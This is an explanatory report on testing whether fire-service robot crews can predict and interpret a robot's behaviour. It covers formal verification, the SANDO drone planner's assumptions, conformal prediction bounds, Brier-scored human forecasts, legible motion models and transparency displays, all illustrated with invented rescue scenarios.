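Engineers have partial remedies for these gaps. *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (2022) gives each part of an inspection robot a contract stating what it guarantees, and uses AJPF to check that the decision-making agent meets its contract. The vision software and the motors need separate evidence, by whatever method suits them. *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (2016) describes how to translate the agent and a model of its environment into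 PRISM, a tool that calculates probabilities. For the smoke robot, the result might be a 97 per cent chance of reaching the door within 40 steps. This is much closer to what a rescuer wants to know, but it is only as accurate as the probabilities the engineers supplied. The same paper proposes letting the agent run such calculations during the mission to choose between its options. That might improve its decisions, but its partner would then have to predict the outcome of a calculation she cannot see.

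Another remedy is a monitor that checks the robot's behaviour during operation and raises an alarm when the robot breaks a rule. Farrell and colleagues describe one that checked the distance between an overhead robot and a human worker in a simulated warehouse. In the project on the space-debris arm, monitors detected faults that the researchers had deliberately introduced. A monitor needs no model of the building, but it detects a breach only when it occurs, so the robot also needs a safe response.

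Rule-based programs are easier to check than neural networks, but learned systems typically scale better, according to Farrell and colleagues. A fire service that wants a proof may therefore have to accept a robot with fewer behaviours. That could help predictability, since fewer behaviours are also easier for the crew to learn.

### Keeping clear of everywhere an obstacle could go

A drone in a damaged building cannot predict where people or debris will move next. Reachable-set planning therefore keeps the drone away from every place they could reach in the time available. In New Atlas' *MIT's drone brain neutralizes hazards in disaster zones*, Kota Kondo, the lead developer of a planner called SANDO, says the planner needs to know only the obstacles' top speed. *SANDO* (Kondo, Tordesillas and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the news report, sets further conditions.

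The planner divides the flight ahead into pieces of equal duration. For each piece, it enlarges the box around each obstacle by the furthest the obstacle could have moved by the end of that piece. If the obstacle's top speed is *v* and each piece lasts *d* seconds, the enlargement for piece *k* is *v* × *k* × *d*, counting pieces from 1. The planner also adds margins for errors in the obstacle's estimated position and for the drone's size. It then carves corridors out of the remaining free space and requires each piece of the flight path to stay inside one. The proof that the drone will not hit anything is that the drone is inside its corridor, the obstacle is inside its enlarged box, and the corridor and box do not overlap.

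On the real drone, Kondo and colleagues set the top speed to 0.6 metres per second and the buffer to 0.3 metres. If each piece lasted half a second (an invented figure), the box would grow by 0.3 metres on every side for the first piece and by 1.5 metres for the fifth. A cruder planner would use 1.5 metres throughout. In the most crowded simulation, with 200 obstacles, about 130 of them moving, such a planner succeeded in 30 per cent of runs and SANDO succeeded in all of them.

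The guarantee depends on five assumptions, and Kondo and colleagues are frank about how they fared on the real drone.

| Assumption | How it can fail | On the real drone |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacles stay under the stated top speed | Someone runs | Limit 0.6 m/s; obstacles moved at about 0.5 m/s |
| Errors in estimated position fit within the buffer | Noisy sensing | Buffer 0.3 m; average errors 0.29 to 0.43 m where the team could measure them |
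| The estimated size is at least the true size | The sensor sees only the end of a long object | Foam obstacles were compact, about 0.3 m across |
| The drone follows its planned path exactly | A heavy drone responds slowly | Typical deviation 0.21 to 0.57 m |
| Any moving obstacle that the drone is not yet tracking is in space it has not yet observed | The drone has mapped an object but not noticed that it moves | In one flight, tracking began 1.2 s before the closest approach |

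The 0.3 metre buffer has to cover errors in position, size and path combined, but the position errors alone used it up. Kondo and colleagues therefore accept that the guarantee does not strictly hold on their hardware.

The speed limit for people matters when flying such a drone near rescuers, because an adult in no hurry walks at roughly 1.3 metres per second, more than twice the limit in the experiments. If the fire service raised the limit to that speed, the box around each person would grow by 3.25 metres on every side by the fifth half-second piece, leaving no free space in an ordinary corridor. A drone that finds no new path keeps to its previous plan, which ends in a hover. The guarantee lasts only until the end of that plan, so a person could then walk into the hovering drone.

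Sensing made the largest difference in simulation. When the planner received the obstacles' true positions, it reached its goal without a collision in all ten runs at each of three levels of crowding. With only a simulated depth camera, it succeeded at its best settings in 80, 60 and 40 per cent of runs as the crowding increased. Kondo and colleagues attribute the collisions mainly to the drone detecting moving obstacles only once they were close. Ten runs per level are few, and the Wilson interval for 8 successes in 10 is 49 to 94 per cent. Still, the drop is large enough that a buyer should ask how the drone will sense obstacles before asking about the theorem.

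The real drone completed 12 flights among moving obstacles without a collision. By the formula for clean runs, the 95 per cent upper bound on the collision rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/12), or about 22 per cent. A drone that crashed on one flight in five would still have about a 7 per cent chance of completing all 12. The 22 per cent figure also depends on treating the flights as repetitions of one trial, but four had a single obstacle and eight had five. Only one flight involved a walking person, and a single clean flight excludes only collision rates above 95 per cent. New Atlas rightly cautions that 12 flights do not prove the drone ready for every disaster.

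But judging SANDO on the 12 flights alone would be unfair. If the proof is sound, SANDO can collide with a moving obstacle only if an assumption is broken or its plan has expired, and engineers can measure how often those occur without waiting for a crash. For example, every flight yields many readings of position error. A buyer with a limited budget for flying would probably learn more from taking these measurements in smoke and among people than from another dozen collision-free flights in a tidy hall.

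None of this helps a rescuer predict the drone's route. On the real drone, the planner recalculates about 28 to 56 times a second. It also runs several solvers in parallel and accepts the first workable path any of them finds, so the same scene might produce different routes. She could reasonably trust the drone to avoid her without knowing which side it will pass on.

### Bounds learned from past errors

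Enlarging a box by the furthest an obstacle could move allows for the worst case. Conformal prediction instead sets the margin from the errors a predictor made in earlier runs. Kondo and colleagues mention a drone planner by Stamouli and others that uses this method. The planner gives a probability of safety without assuming a particular error distribution, but only at separate instants and, so far, only in open spaces.

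The method is simple enough for a fire service to use. In an invented example, software on the crew's tablet predicts where the smoke robot will be in two seconds. Testers carry out 99 calibration runs and record one prediction error from each. The 90th smallest error is 0.6 metres. The tablet then draws a circle of that radius around each predicted position, and on average the robot will be inside the circle at least 90 per cent of the time.

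This follows because, if the next run is of the same kind as the 99 before it, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. In 90 of those places, it is no larger than the 90th smallest calibration error. For *n* runs and a target coverage *c*, the tester takes the error ranked (*n* + 1) × *c*, rounded up. A 99 per cent circle therefore needs at least 99 runs, and with exactly 99 its radius is the largest error.

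The circle's coverage is an average over possible sets of calibration runs and over places. Coverage varies by chance from one set to another, and about 6 in every 100 sets of 99 runs would give a circle that catches less than 85 per cent of later positions. Coverage also varies between easy and hard places. Out of 100 runs, the circle might catch the robot in 78 of 80 corridor runs but only 12 of 20 doorway runs. That makes 90 in total, but for a firefighter kneeling in a doorway, the circle is right only 60 per cent of the time. Calibrating doorways separately, with their own runs, corrects this.

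A change in conditions does more damage, because the counting argument holds only if the new run is of the same kind as the old ones. Suppose the testers calibrated the tablet in clear air, and thick smoke doubles every error. The circle then contains the robot only when the error in clear air would have been under 0.3 metres. If 60 of the 99 calibration errors were that small, coverage falls to about 60 per cent while the tablet still shows 90 per cent. Crews can also cause such a change themselves. If they trust the circle and work closer to the robot, the robot has to swerve more often than it did during calibration. The operating envelope should therefore state the conditions of the calibration runs, and somebody should keep comparing new errors with the old ones.

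### The system's forecast of its own competence

A robot can also estimate its own chance of success. Before it enters a flat, the smoke robot might report an 80 per cent chance of searching every room within ten minutes. Testers check such estimates by taking all the searches for which it reported 80 per cent and counting how often it succeeded. The estimates are calibrated if it succeeded in about 80 per cent of those searches and its success rate also matches its estimates at other levels.

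Calibrated reports can still be of little use. The robot described earlier fails only in wet rooms, which make up 10 of the 100. If it reported a 90 per cent chance of success for every room, it would be perfectly calibrated, but a crew that knew its record would learn nothing from the reports. If it reported close to 100 per cent for dry rooms and close to zero for wet ones, it would be just as well calibrated and far more useful. A test should measure both calibration and how well the reports distinguish the rooms where the robot will succeed from those where it will fail.

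*Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-robot Teams* (Norton et al., 2022) arranges its metrics around a four-stage cycle. The robot assesses its proficiency, the robot communicates that assessment, the person forms an understanding of it, and the robot perceives the person's intentions and the person's own assessment. The cycle can run before, during or after a task. Separating the stages helps a tester find where a good estimate is miscommunicated or misunderstood. Suppose the robot calculates a 70 per cent chance of success and succeeds in 70 of 100 such cases, but the tablet displays the estimate as an amber light and the operator takes amber to mean "probably not". The estimate is sound, so the tester should change the display to show a number instead of a light. Israelsen and Ahmed would class the result as disuse, meaning that people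 leave a system idle when it could have helped.

A more serious weakness is that a robot usually assesses itself with the same sensors it works with. If smoke registers as a wall, the robot may report high confidence that it has searched the whole corridor. Testers should therefore include cases in which a sensor fails without any sign of trouble, and check whether the robot's confidence drops.

### Asking the partner for a forecast

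Bounds and self-assessments come from engineers and machines, so a tester has to ask the human partner what she can foresee. Asking her to forecast the robot's actions gives better evidence than asking whether she finds it predictable, because a forecast can turn out to be wrong. Israelsen and Ahmed cite an experiment by Dzindolet and others in which feedback about a system's performance tended to raise people's reported trust, but their behaviour did not match what they reported.

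The tester starts a run, live or in a simulator, and pauses it just before the robot has to choose an action. The crew member, who has the view and information the contract specifies, gets a few seconds to divide 100 per cent among the robot's six possible actions. The tester records her answer and lets the run continue. Seeing what the robot did trains her for the next trial, so it is best not to show her until the session is over, unless the purpose is to measure how fast people learn.

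Testers learn more by asking for probabilities than for a single guess. Suppose, in an invented trial, that two crew members both expect the robot to continue, one with 55 per cent confidence and the other with 100, but it reverses. The second is less prepared for this and may be in its path. The Brier score takes account of the difference in confidence. For each possible action, the tester subtracts the outcome (1 if the robot took that action, 0 if it did not) from the forecast probability and squares the result. The score is the sum of these squares.

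| Action | Her forecast | What happened | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn back | 0.6 | 1 | 0.16 |
| Stop and scan | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Continue along the corridor | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Enter a room | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Wait for a command | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Signal a find | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | | | 0.22 |

Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, and complete confidence in the wrong action scores 2. Someone who gives all six actions the same probability always scores 0.83. If the robot had continued along the corridor, the forecast in the table would have scored 1.22, which is worse than giving every action the same probability.

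The score also rewards honesty. If the crew member's real beliefs are those in the table and she reports them, she can expect an average score of 0.58. If she instead puts 100 per cent on turning back to look decisive, she can expect to score 0 in 60 per cent of trials and 2 in the rest, which gives a worse average of 0.8.

A Brier score means little without a baseline. Suppose the robot's choices in the test are 30 per cent continuing, 20 per cent each for entering, scanning and turning back, and 5 per cent each for waiting and signalling. A person who knew only these frequencies and gave them as her forecast every time would average 0.785. If trained crews average 0.31, their error is about 60 per cent lower, and that reduction measures what they know about the robot beyond how often it makes each choice. Testing people without the two hours of training would show how much of the reduction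 is due to the training.

The Brier score should accompany, not replace, the contract's 90 per cent mark. The score treats all wrong actions alike, so the service still needs the separate 1 per cent limit on unforeseen turns towards the crew. It also still needs the correction for several answers from one person.

### What experiments on forecasting AI have found

Published experiments on how well people predict AI behavior mostly concern software that classifies data or answers questions, not robots. Several tested models that newer ones have since surpassed, so the error rates they report are out of date. Their methods, and the kinds of mistakes people made, are still useful to someone designing a test.

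Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, asked people to predict the output of programs that classified text and tabular data, before and after seeing explanations of the programs' behaviour. When testing people on new items, they withheld explanations of those items, which could have given the answer away. Of the five kinds of explanation, only two clearly improved people's predictions, each in one type of test. People's ratings of the explanations did not indicate which had helped them. A fire service that chooses between two tablet displays by asking crews which they prefer could easily pick the wrong one.

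People also predict what a machine will do by generalising from what they have seen it do. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected about 19,000 of these generalisations across 79 tasks. They showed people how a language model had answered one question and asked how this changed their expectations about another. When mistakes would be serious, more capable models sometimes did worse on the questions people would choose to use them for, because good answers in one area led people to expect too much in another. Similarly, a rescuer who has watched a robot climb a cluttered staircase may assume that it can cross a wet floor, which would be a fair guess about a human colleague. Rescuers' training should therefore include tasks that look easy but that the robot fails.

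*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) reports no range of tasks easy enough that people could rely on the models completely. Human expectations had some predictive value, since the models failed more often on tasks that people considered harder, but the models also made mistakes on easy ones. Newer models were less likely to avoid a question and more likely to give a plausible wrong answer, and people who checked the answers often missed the errors. A forecasting test made up only of hard cases, where everybody expects failures, would therefore miss the failures that surprise people most.

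Later work has tried to predict AI performance from the demands of the task. Zhou, Pacchiardi, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, rated questions on 18 scales, such as the knowledge and reasoning they require, and measured how well 15 language models handled different levels of each. A statistical model that used these ratings predicted success on individual questions better than methods that worked directly from the text, especially for new kinds of task. A similar approach might work for rescue robots, with scales for smoke, clutter, slope and doorway width. An officer could then rate a corridor and estimate the robot's chance of success. But the study does not show that a rescuer could make such predictions about a robot, because it used a statistical model to make predictions about language models. The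 officer also could not use an estimate of success to predict the robot's next move.

These studies give a fire service good reasons to run its own test and several ways to avoid spoiling it, but the service cannot use them to predict how a firefighter standing beside a tracked robot would score.

### How far ahead the forecast has to reach

Suppose a crew member forecasts each action of the smoke robot correctly 95 per cent of the time, well above what the contract requires. She wants to send it round a whole floor, a trip of 20 actions, and to know its route before it leaves. If her errors are independent, her chance of forecasting all 20 actions correctly is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. To have a 90 per cent chance, she would need to forecast each action correctly about 99.5 per cent of the time.

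How often she predicts a whole route correctly depends heavily on whether her errors are independent. With the same score for single steps, she could be right about the entire route in as many as 95 per cent of trips if all her errors fell in the same few trips, or in none if each trip contained exactly one error. The only way to find out how often she is right about a whole route is to test forecasts of complete trips.

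Planning further ahead also makes bounds more restrictive. Kondo and colleagues varied the length of SANDO's plans in their most crowded simulation, using onboard sensing and ten runs for each setting. The planner succeeded in 40 per cent of runs when it planned two or three metres ahead, in 20 per cent at four metres, and in 10 per cent at five or six. Longer plans give obstacles more time to move, so the boxes around them grow and the corridors shrink.

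A more distant forecast can be easier, however. The partner of the robot that turned at random could forecast its return better than its position on the way. The specifier should choose the horizon based on what the partner has to decide. The firefighter in the doorway needs to forecast the next action, perhaps three seconds ahead, and can revise her forecast after every move. The officer who allocates floors to robots must commit at the start, but she needs to forecast only the time of return and the list of rooms searched. The two should have separate requirements and tests.

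### When the software changes

An update can make a crew's forecasts less accurate even if it improves the robot. Suppose testers saved 200 paused scenes from the original test, in which crews gave 192 correct forecasts, or 96 per cent (all these figures are invented). The supplier then releases a version that properly searches 94 rooms in 100, up from 90. It chooses a different action from the old version in 14 of the saved scenes, and the crews had forecast all 14 correctly. If nobody tells the crews about the change, they will make the same forecasts and their score will drop to 178, or 89 per cent, which is below the contract's pass mark.

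Which evidence has to be renewed depends on what has changed. If engineers alter the agent's rules, they have to run the model checker again, which takes computing time but no tests in a burning building. If they replace only the neural network that detects people, the proof about the rules remains valid because it covered every combination of beliefs. The crew may still see the robot behave very differently, since the new network will produce those beliefs at different moments. The tablet's circle and the robot's estimates of its own competence need new calibration runs after any change that could affect their errors.

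Before each release, the supplier can run the new version on all the saved scenes and list every action that has changed, which makes it fairly easy to find out what crews have to relearn. Trainers then brief the crews on that list and test them again on the changed scenes. They also test them on a sample of the unchanged scenes, because crews told that the robot behaves differently may start to doubt forecasts that are still correct. The contract should give the fire service the right to hold back an update until its crews have passed.

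## Testing interpretability: reading a system from its movements and displays

The smoke robot's contract requires the operator to state the robot's current goal within five seconds of a change of plan, while also answering the radio. The operator can look at a tablet, but a firefighter kneeling in a doorway has no hand free for one and has to infer the goal from how the robot moves. The fire service has to test both people, and for both to succeed, the designer has to consider how the robot moves as well as what the tablet shows.

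### Inferring a goal from part of a path

Suppose the robot is driving towards two neighbouring rooms, A and B, and the firefighter in the doorway of B wants to know before it arrives whether it is coming to her. People generally expect something moving towards a goal to take an efficient route, so she can judge how much of a detour the robot's path so far would be if it were heading to each room. The room with the smaller detour is the more likely destination.

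In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) defined motion as predictable if it matches the path that someone who knows the goal would expect, and as legible if someone who sees the path can quickly and confidently infer the goal. Predictability in this sense is narrower than a partner's general ability to forecast what a robot will do, because it assumes the goal is known.

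Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015), in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, give a formula for the observer's inference, which in slightly simplified notation is:

P(*G* | path so far) ∝ P(*G*) × exp( −[ *C* + *V*(here) − *V*(start) ] )

*P*(*G*) is how likely she thought goal *G* was beforehand. *C* is the cost of the path so far, and *V*(here) and *V*(start) are the lowest possible costs of reaching *G* from the robot's present position and from its starting point. The expression in square brackets is therefore the extra cost of the detour. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the results for all the goals still need scaling to add up to 1.

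In an example with invented distances, both rooms are 10 metres from the start and each metre counts as one unit of cost. The robot has driven 4 metres and has at least 6.5 metres left to reach A, or 8 metres to reach B. The detour is therefore half a metre if it is going to A and 2 metres if it is going to B. If the firefighter thought the rooms equally likely at first, the odds on A are now exp(−0.5) to exp(−2), or about 4.5 to 1, a probability of 82 per cent.

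A path's legibility score is the average probability that an observer gives to the true goal as the robot moves, with more weight on early moments because the goal becomes obvious near the end of any path. If she gives the right room 55, 60, 75 and 95 per cent in four successive seconds, and the weights are 4, 3, 2 and 1, the score is about 0.65. A legible planner looks for the path with the highest score, while a predictable planner looks for the path with the lowest cost.

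### When the observer suspects a fault

This formula assumes that the observer is certain the robot has one of the goals on her list. *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2020) shows that a path can therefore score well even if it is very wasteful for the true goal, as long as it is even more wasteful for the others. In the paper's example, an office robot fetches either coffee or mail and cannot drive back the way it came. If it wanders so far that it can no longer reach the mail, the detour counts under the formula as a clear signal that it is fetching coffee. A manager watching it might well think it had some other goal, such as emptying the bins.

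They therefore add an "unknown" hypothesis, which covers both a goal that the observer has not thought of and a malfunction. She has no particular expectations of such a robot, so the hypothesis gives every possible path the same small probability. She normally considers it less likely than the known hypotheses to begin with. As she watches, she updates all of them by Bayes' rule:

P(hypothesis | path so far) ∝ P(path so far | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis)

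Sreedharan and colleagues then derive all their measures from these updated probabilities. Explicability is the total probability of every hypothesis except "unknown", so it is high when she can fit the path to something she expected the robot might do. Legibility is the total probability of the known hypotheses that have the robot's true goal. Predictability is the probability she gives to the rest of the path that the robot in fact plans to take:

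P(rest of path | path so far) = Σ P(rest of path | path so far, hypothesis) × P(hypothesis | path so far)

In an invented example, the firefighter initially assigns probabilities to the robot's destination: 0.45 to room A, 0.45 to room B and 0.10 to "unknown". The robot is going to A, and its designer can choose a straight path, a path that curves away from B, or a wide loop.

| Path she sees | Probability of the path if going to A | If going to B | If unknown | Updated: A | Updated: B | Updated: unknown |
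|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.01 |
| Curved away from B | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Wide loop | 0.005 | 0.00005 | 0.05 | 0.31 | under 0.01 | 0.69 |

For the straight path, she multiplies 0.45 by 0.50 for A, 0.45 by 0.40 for B and 0.10 by 0.05 for "unknown", which gives 0.225, 0.18 and 0.005. She then divides each result by their sum, 0.41, to get the updated probabilities.

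The straight path leaves her almost undecided between the rooms, whereas the curve makes her fairly sure of A at the same stage. But if she had known beforehand that the robot was going to A, she would have given the straight path a probability of 50 per cent and the curve 10 per cent, so the straight path is more predictable in Dragan's sense. The curve also leaves her suspicion of a fault at about 10 per cent, where it began, while a straight path would have reduced it to about 1 per cent.

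The extra hypothesis leads her to conclude from the loop that she probably does not understand the robot. Otherwise she would be 99 per cent sure that it was going to A, and a planner that maximised legibility would prefer the loop to the curve. *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) had already dealt with this problem differently, by limiting how far a legible path may depart from what an observer would expect. In its user studies, legibility rose within the limit, but motion beyond it confused people and made them less confident that they knew the robot's intent.

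Training can reduce the conflict. Suppose the crew learns that the robot swings wide on purpose, and the firefighter now gives the curve a probability of 0.40 if the robot is going to A. After seeing the same curve, she gives A a probability of 96 per cent and "unknown" under 3 per cent, and the curve no longer surprises her much. Sreedharan and colleagues also expect an observer to tolerate detours better if she knows that the robot is trying to be legible. But they warn that she is then reasoning about a robot that reasons about her, which is considerably harder to model.

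### Where the measures come apart

Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018), in *Explicability?*, give small grid examples in which a robot's behaviour is explicable or predictable but not both. If several routes to a known goal are equally short, each is explicable, but the observer can't tell which one the robot will take until it commits to one. In another example, a robot avoids the direct route because its arm sticks out to one side and might hit a wall. An observer who hasn't thought about the arm finds the detour odd, but after the first step she can predict the rest of the route because there is only one way to complete it.

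The firefighter in the doorway can get out of the way if she can predict the rest of the robot's path, even if she finds it odd. The operator may need more than that, because he has to decide whether to stop the robot, and an odd path may mean that it is avoiding something he has not noticed.

An explicable path can also mislead. Suppose the robot enters room A to place a radio relay, and drives exactly as it would to search the room. The firefighter has no reason to be surprised, so the path is fully explicable, but she wrongly thinks the robot is searching. If she has never heard that the robot places relays, she is unlikely to work out its real goal from its movements. Trainers should therefore teach the crew every goal the robot can have.

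To calculate these scores for a real robot, a tester also has to find out what people expect of it. Sreedharan and colleagues describe a common formula in which the probability of a path falls exponentially with its cost, at a rate set by a constant, β. A high β represents an observer who expects near-perfect efficiency. With β at zero, every path is equally likely, which gives the "unknown" hypothesis. In the earlier example of the two detours, halving β from 1 to 0.5 would lower the probability of room A from 82 to 68 per cent. The tester would have to estimate β from people's answers.

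Chakraborti and colleagues think it is reasonable to assume a preference for short paths in movement, but they find expectations about whole tasks harder to model. For example, nobody can deduce from distances whether a crew expects the robot to scan a room before entering it. Some researchers infer such expectations from many people's ratings, but Chakraborti and colleagues doubt how well those averages apply to an individual.

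### What people inferred from robots' movements

In the 2015 study, Dragan and colleagues had 18 people prepare tea orders with a two-armed robot. The robot reached for one of four coloured cups, and the participant had to work out which one and fetch the matching ingredients from colour-coded bins. Each participant worked with three versions of the robot, in varying order. One moved predictably, one moved legibly, and the third used "functional" motion, which only has to reach the goal without collisions. The researchers chose the least legible of several functional paths, so this version represents a bad case. All the paths took the same time. The comparison used a tea order for which two possible cups stood close together.

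The main measure was coordination time, which ran from the robot's first movement until the participant named the right cup or reached for the right ingredients. It was 33 per cent shorter with legible than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 participants were faster. It was much longer with functional motion than with either. When the cups were far apart, legible motion had no advantage over predictable motion, presumably because a direct reach already made the goal clear.

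Legible motion did not make the whole task significantly faster (*p* = 0.27). Some participants guessed the cup early but then looked back at the robot to check, which used up part of the time they had saved. The non-significant result may understate the benefit, since 15 of the 18 participants finished sooner with legible motion. If the two kinds of motion were equally fast, a split at least that uneven would occur less than 1 per cent of the time. Even so, a fire service should not expect legible motion to cut the five seconds in its contract by a third on the evidence of a robot arm reaching for cups.

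Participants' opinions did not reliably distinguish legibility from predictability. They tended to rate the legible motion as more predictable too, and some called the efficient motion inefficient. Dragan and colleagues suspected that people were rationalising, by believing they had expected whichever motion was easier to work with. In an online follow-up, 16 people first thought about the motion they expected and then watched videos, without having to guess a goal. They chose the predictable motion about 70 per cent of the time. Testers should therefore ask people what motion they expect before the robot moves.

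Several participants also read intentions into the functional motion, which came from a partly random search for a path. One said the robot had "tricked" him or her, and another thought it was searching before it chose a cup. In the terms of the later model, both attributed to the robot a goal it did not have, rather than considering the motion meaningless. A tester would miss such errors if the answer sheet offered only the real goals.

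Sreedharan and colleagues tested their model by showing online participants maps of an office robot's path. In one experiment, they told participants that the robot might be fetching coffee, fetching mail or doing something else, and they added a plant and a rubbish bin to the map. One group saw a detour that the older measure would count as strong evidence for coffee, but 27 of the 30 people in that group answered that the robot was fetching neither coffee nor mail. In the group that saw a more direct path, 28 of 31 correctly answered coffee.

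The difference is too large to be due to chance. But both groups saw the plant and the bin, so the experiment can't show how people would have read the detour without them. One of these objects also lay in the direction of the detour, and some people may have thought the robot was heading for it. They would then have had a definite wrong answer rather than a suspicion that something was faulty.

Their other two experiments tested how surprising people found a path. The model predicts that a detour will be more surprising if the robot had many better routes available. In the first experiment, 22 people compared the same detour on two maps. They rated its surprise at 8.2 out of 10 on the map with more good routes and 7.6 on the map with fewer (*p* = 0.04). If this holds for real robots, a strange swerve in an open hall will worry a crew slightly more than the same swerve among rubble. The model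 also predicts that a path will be no more surprising if it fits one expected goal than if it fits two. Groups of 31 and 32 people gave average ratings of 1.9 and 2.2 on a seven-point scale, which do not differ significantly (*p* = 0.4). This is only weak support for the prediction, because a test with groups of this size could easily miss a modest difference.

None of the participants wore breathing apparatus, and those online saw a whole map from above, whereas a firefighter at floor level sees a shape in the smoke for a second or two. The experiments are good reason for designers to try a moderate curve and for the fire service to test it on its own crews.

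### What a display can add

A stationary robot has no path for its operator to read, but a display can show why it has stopped, or what its goal is before it starts to move. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes Chen and colleagues' situation awareness-based agent transparency (SAT) model, which sorts what a display might show into three levels. The examples in the table are invented.

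| Level | What the display conveys | On the smoke robot's tablet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current state, goals, intentions and plans | "Returning to door" |
| 2 | Reasoning, and the constraints the system took into account | "Smoke hides far wall" |
| 3 | Expected outcomes, chance of success and uncertainty | "At door in 20 seconds, 80% likely" |

Level 1 serves interpretability most directly. Level 3 helps the operator forecast, so it serves predictability as well. The levels are independent, so a designer could build a display with the first and third but not the second.

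The same paper reports an experiment with a simulated robot that carried supplies for an infantry squad. Participants watched a virtual landscape for threats while monitoring the robot on a screen. Each person used four versions of the display: level 1 alone, levels 1 and 2, all three levels without uncertainty, and all three with it. The experimenters then asked SAGAT-style questions. In SAGAT, a technique for measuring situation awareness, testers freeze a simulation and question the operator.

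People predicted the robot's future state better with three levels than with one or two. They also understood its reasoning better with three levels than with two. Both versions showed the reasoning, so the forecasts may have helped people make sense of it. The choice of display had a modest effect, accounting for roughly 6 or 7 per cent of the variation in scores. Adding uncertainty information brought no further benefit, and reported workload did not differ between the versions.

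The most relevant result for the fire service's requirement is that participants knew the robot's current state about equally well with every display. But every display included level 1, so the experiment can't show how much displaying the current goal helps compared with not displaying it. The service needs a trial with the goal hidden to find that out.

Mercado and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, studied operators who had to make decisions as well as keep watch. The participants commanded a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles, and the software recommended a first and a second plan for each mission. They completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency, and in three of each eight the software was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent.

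The National Academies committee quotes figures showing that adding the software's reasoning to the basic information raised correct use of its recommendations by 11 per cent and correct rejection by 12 per cent. Then adding information about uncertainty raised correct rejection by a further 14 per cent but correct use by only 2 per cent, so it mostly helped people notice when the software was wrong, which is the harder part of relying on it appropriately. Neither workload nor response time rose.

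The uncertainty information did not help in the squad experiment, probably because those participants only had to keep track of the robot, whereas Mercado's had to accept or refuse a plan. An operator who can call the smoke robot back also has a decision to make, so he may benefit from seeing its uncertainty. But people have a strong reason to look for errors in software that is wrong in three missions out of eight, and an operator whose robot has been right for a month might never look at the uncertainty figure. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), a related test of an interface for managing uncrewed vehicles, found that operators performed better when the display showed uncertainty, though usability appeared to fall.

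### Freezing the task and asking

The smoke robot's operator takes the test in a simulator or a training building, with radio messages coming in as they would at a fire. The tester freezes the run at a moment the operator can't predict. The robot stops, the tablet goes blank, and the operator turns away from the corridor so that he has to answer from what he has already taken in. The tester asks what the robot's goal is, which mode it is in and how far it has got. In this invented case, the answers in the log might be "get back to the door", "driving itself" and "halfway".

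The operator should be able to answer "I don't know" or "something is wrong with it". Some runs should include a real fault, such as a blinded range sensor, to test whether the operator notices. In the other runs, the tester counts how often the operator reports a fault that isn't there. If a designer has added curves to the robot's path to make its goal legible, they can use this count to check whether the curves look too strange. The robot's goals should also vary between runs, so that nobody can score well by always giving the most common answer.

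A freeze shows only what the operator knew at that moment, so the tester has to vary how long after a change of plan the freeze occurs. The results below are invented, and they assume that the number of trials has already been adjusted for several answers coming from the same person.

| Delay between change of plan and freeze | Right answers in 200 trials | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 118 | 59% |
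| 5 seconds | 182 | 91% |
| 8 seconds | 192 | 96% |

The contract requires 90 per cent right answers at five seconds. With the allowance for chance, passing takes at least 189 right answers in 200 trials. The robot fails at five seconds but would have passed at eight. At half a metre per second, it travels four metres in eight seconds, so the service can keep crews four metres away, ask for a slower robot, or send the tablet back to its designers.

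The tester must record workload as well as accuracy and delay, because the operator may have answered well only by ignoring the radio. The tester counts how many radio messages the operator answers correctly with the robot running and without it, and asks afterwards how demanding the task was. If two tablets give the same accuracy but crews miss twice as many messages with one of them, the service should choose the other.

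The questions can change what the operator does. An operator who expects to be asked "what is its goal?" every minute will watch the tablet more closely than he would at a fire. The tester can reduce this effect by completing many runs without freezing them and by asking about other things, such as where the operator's colleagues are and how much air they have left.

The tester can adapt the measure from the tea experiment and time how long the firefighter without a tablet takes to say which room the robot is heading for, or to move out of its way. Dragan and colleagues stopped the clock at the right answer, so a wrong first guess only lengthened a participant's time. In a doorway, a wrong guess could put the firefighter in the robot's path, so the tester should record her first answer even if it is wrong.

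Asking people what they expect a robot to do is a better test of whether they understand it than watching where they look. *Why did the Robot do That?*, a 2017 research poster from Carnegie Mellon University, describes neglect tolerance, the length of time people are willing to look away from a robot before checking on it again. It proposes that people will look away for longer if they better understand what the robot will do next. That may be true, but the poster itself calls neglect tolerance a measure of trust, and a firefighter who has completely misunderstood a robot can also look away from it for a long time.

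### Whether an overloaded operator can use a display

The information on the tablet doesn't help an operator who has no attention to spare for it. In the dispute over timing described earlier, the National Academies committee cites Endsley in support of real-time displays and Miller for the view that overloaded operators need the information before or after the operation instead.

The committee reports that Wickens and others reviewed 15 studies of transparent automation and found significant support for its benefits. Displays helped reduce the drop in performance that occurs when people who have been watching a machine work no longer follow it properly. Mercado's experiment and the squad experiment also support Endsley's position, since better displays did not measurably increase workload.

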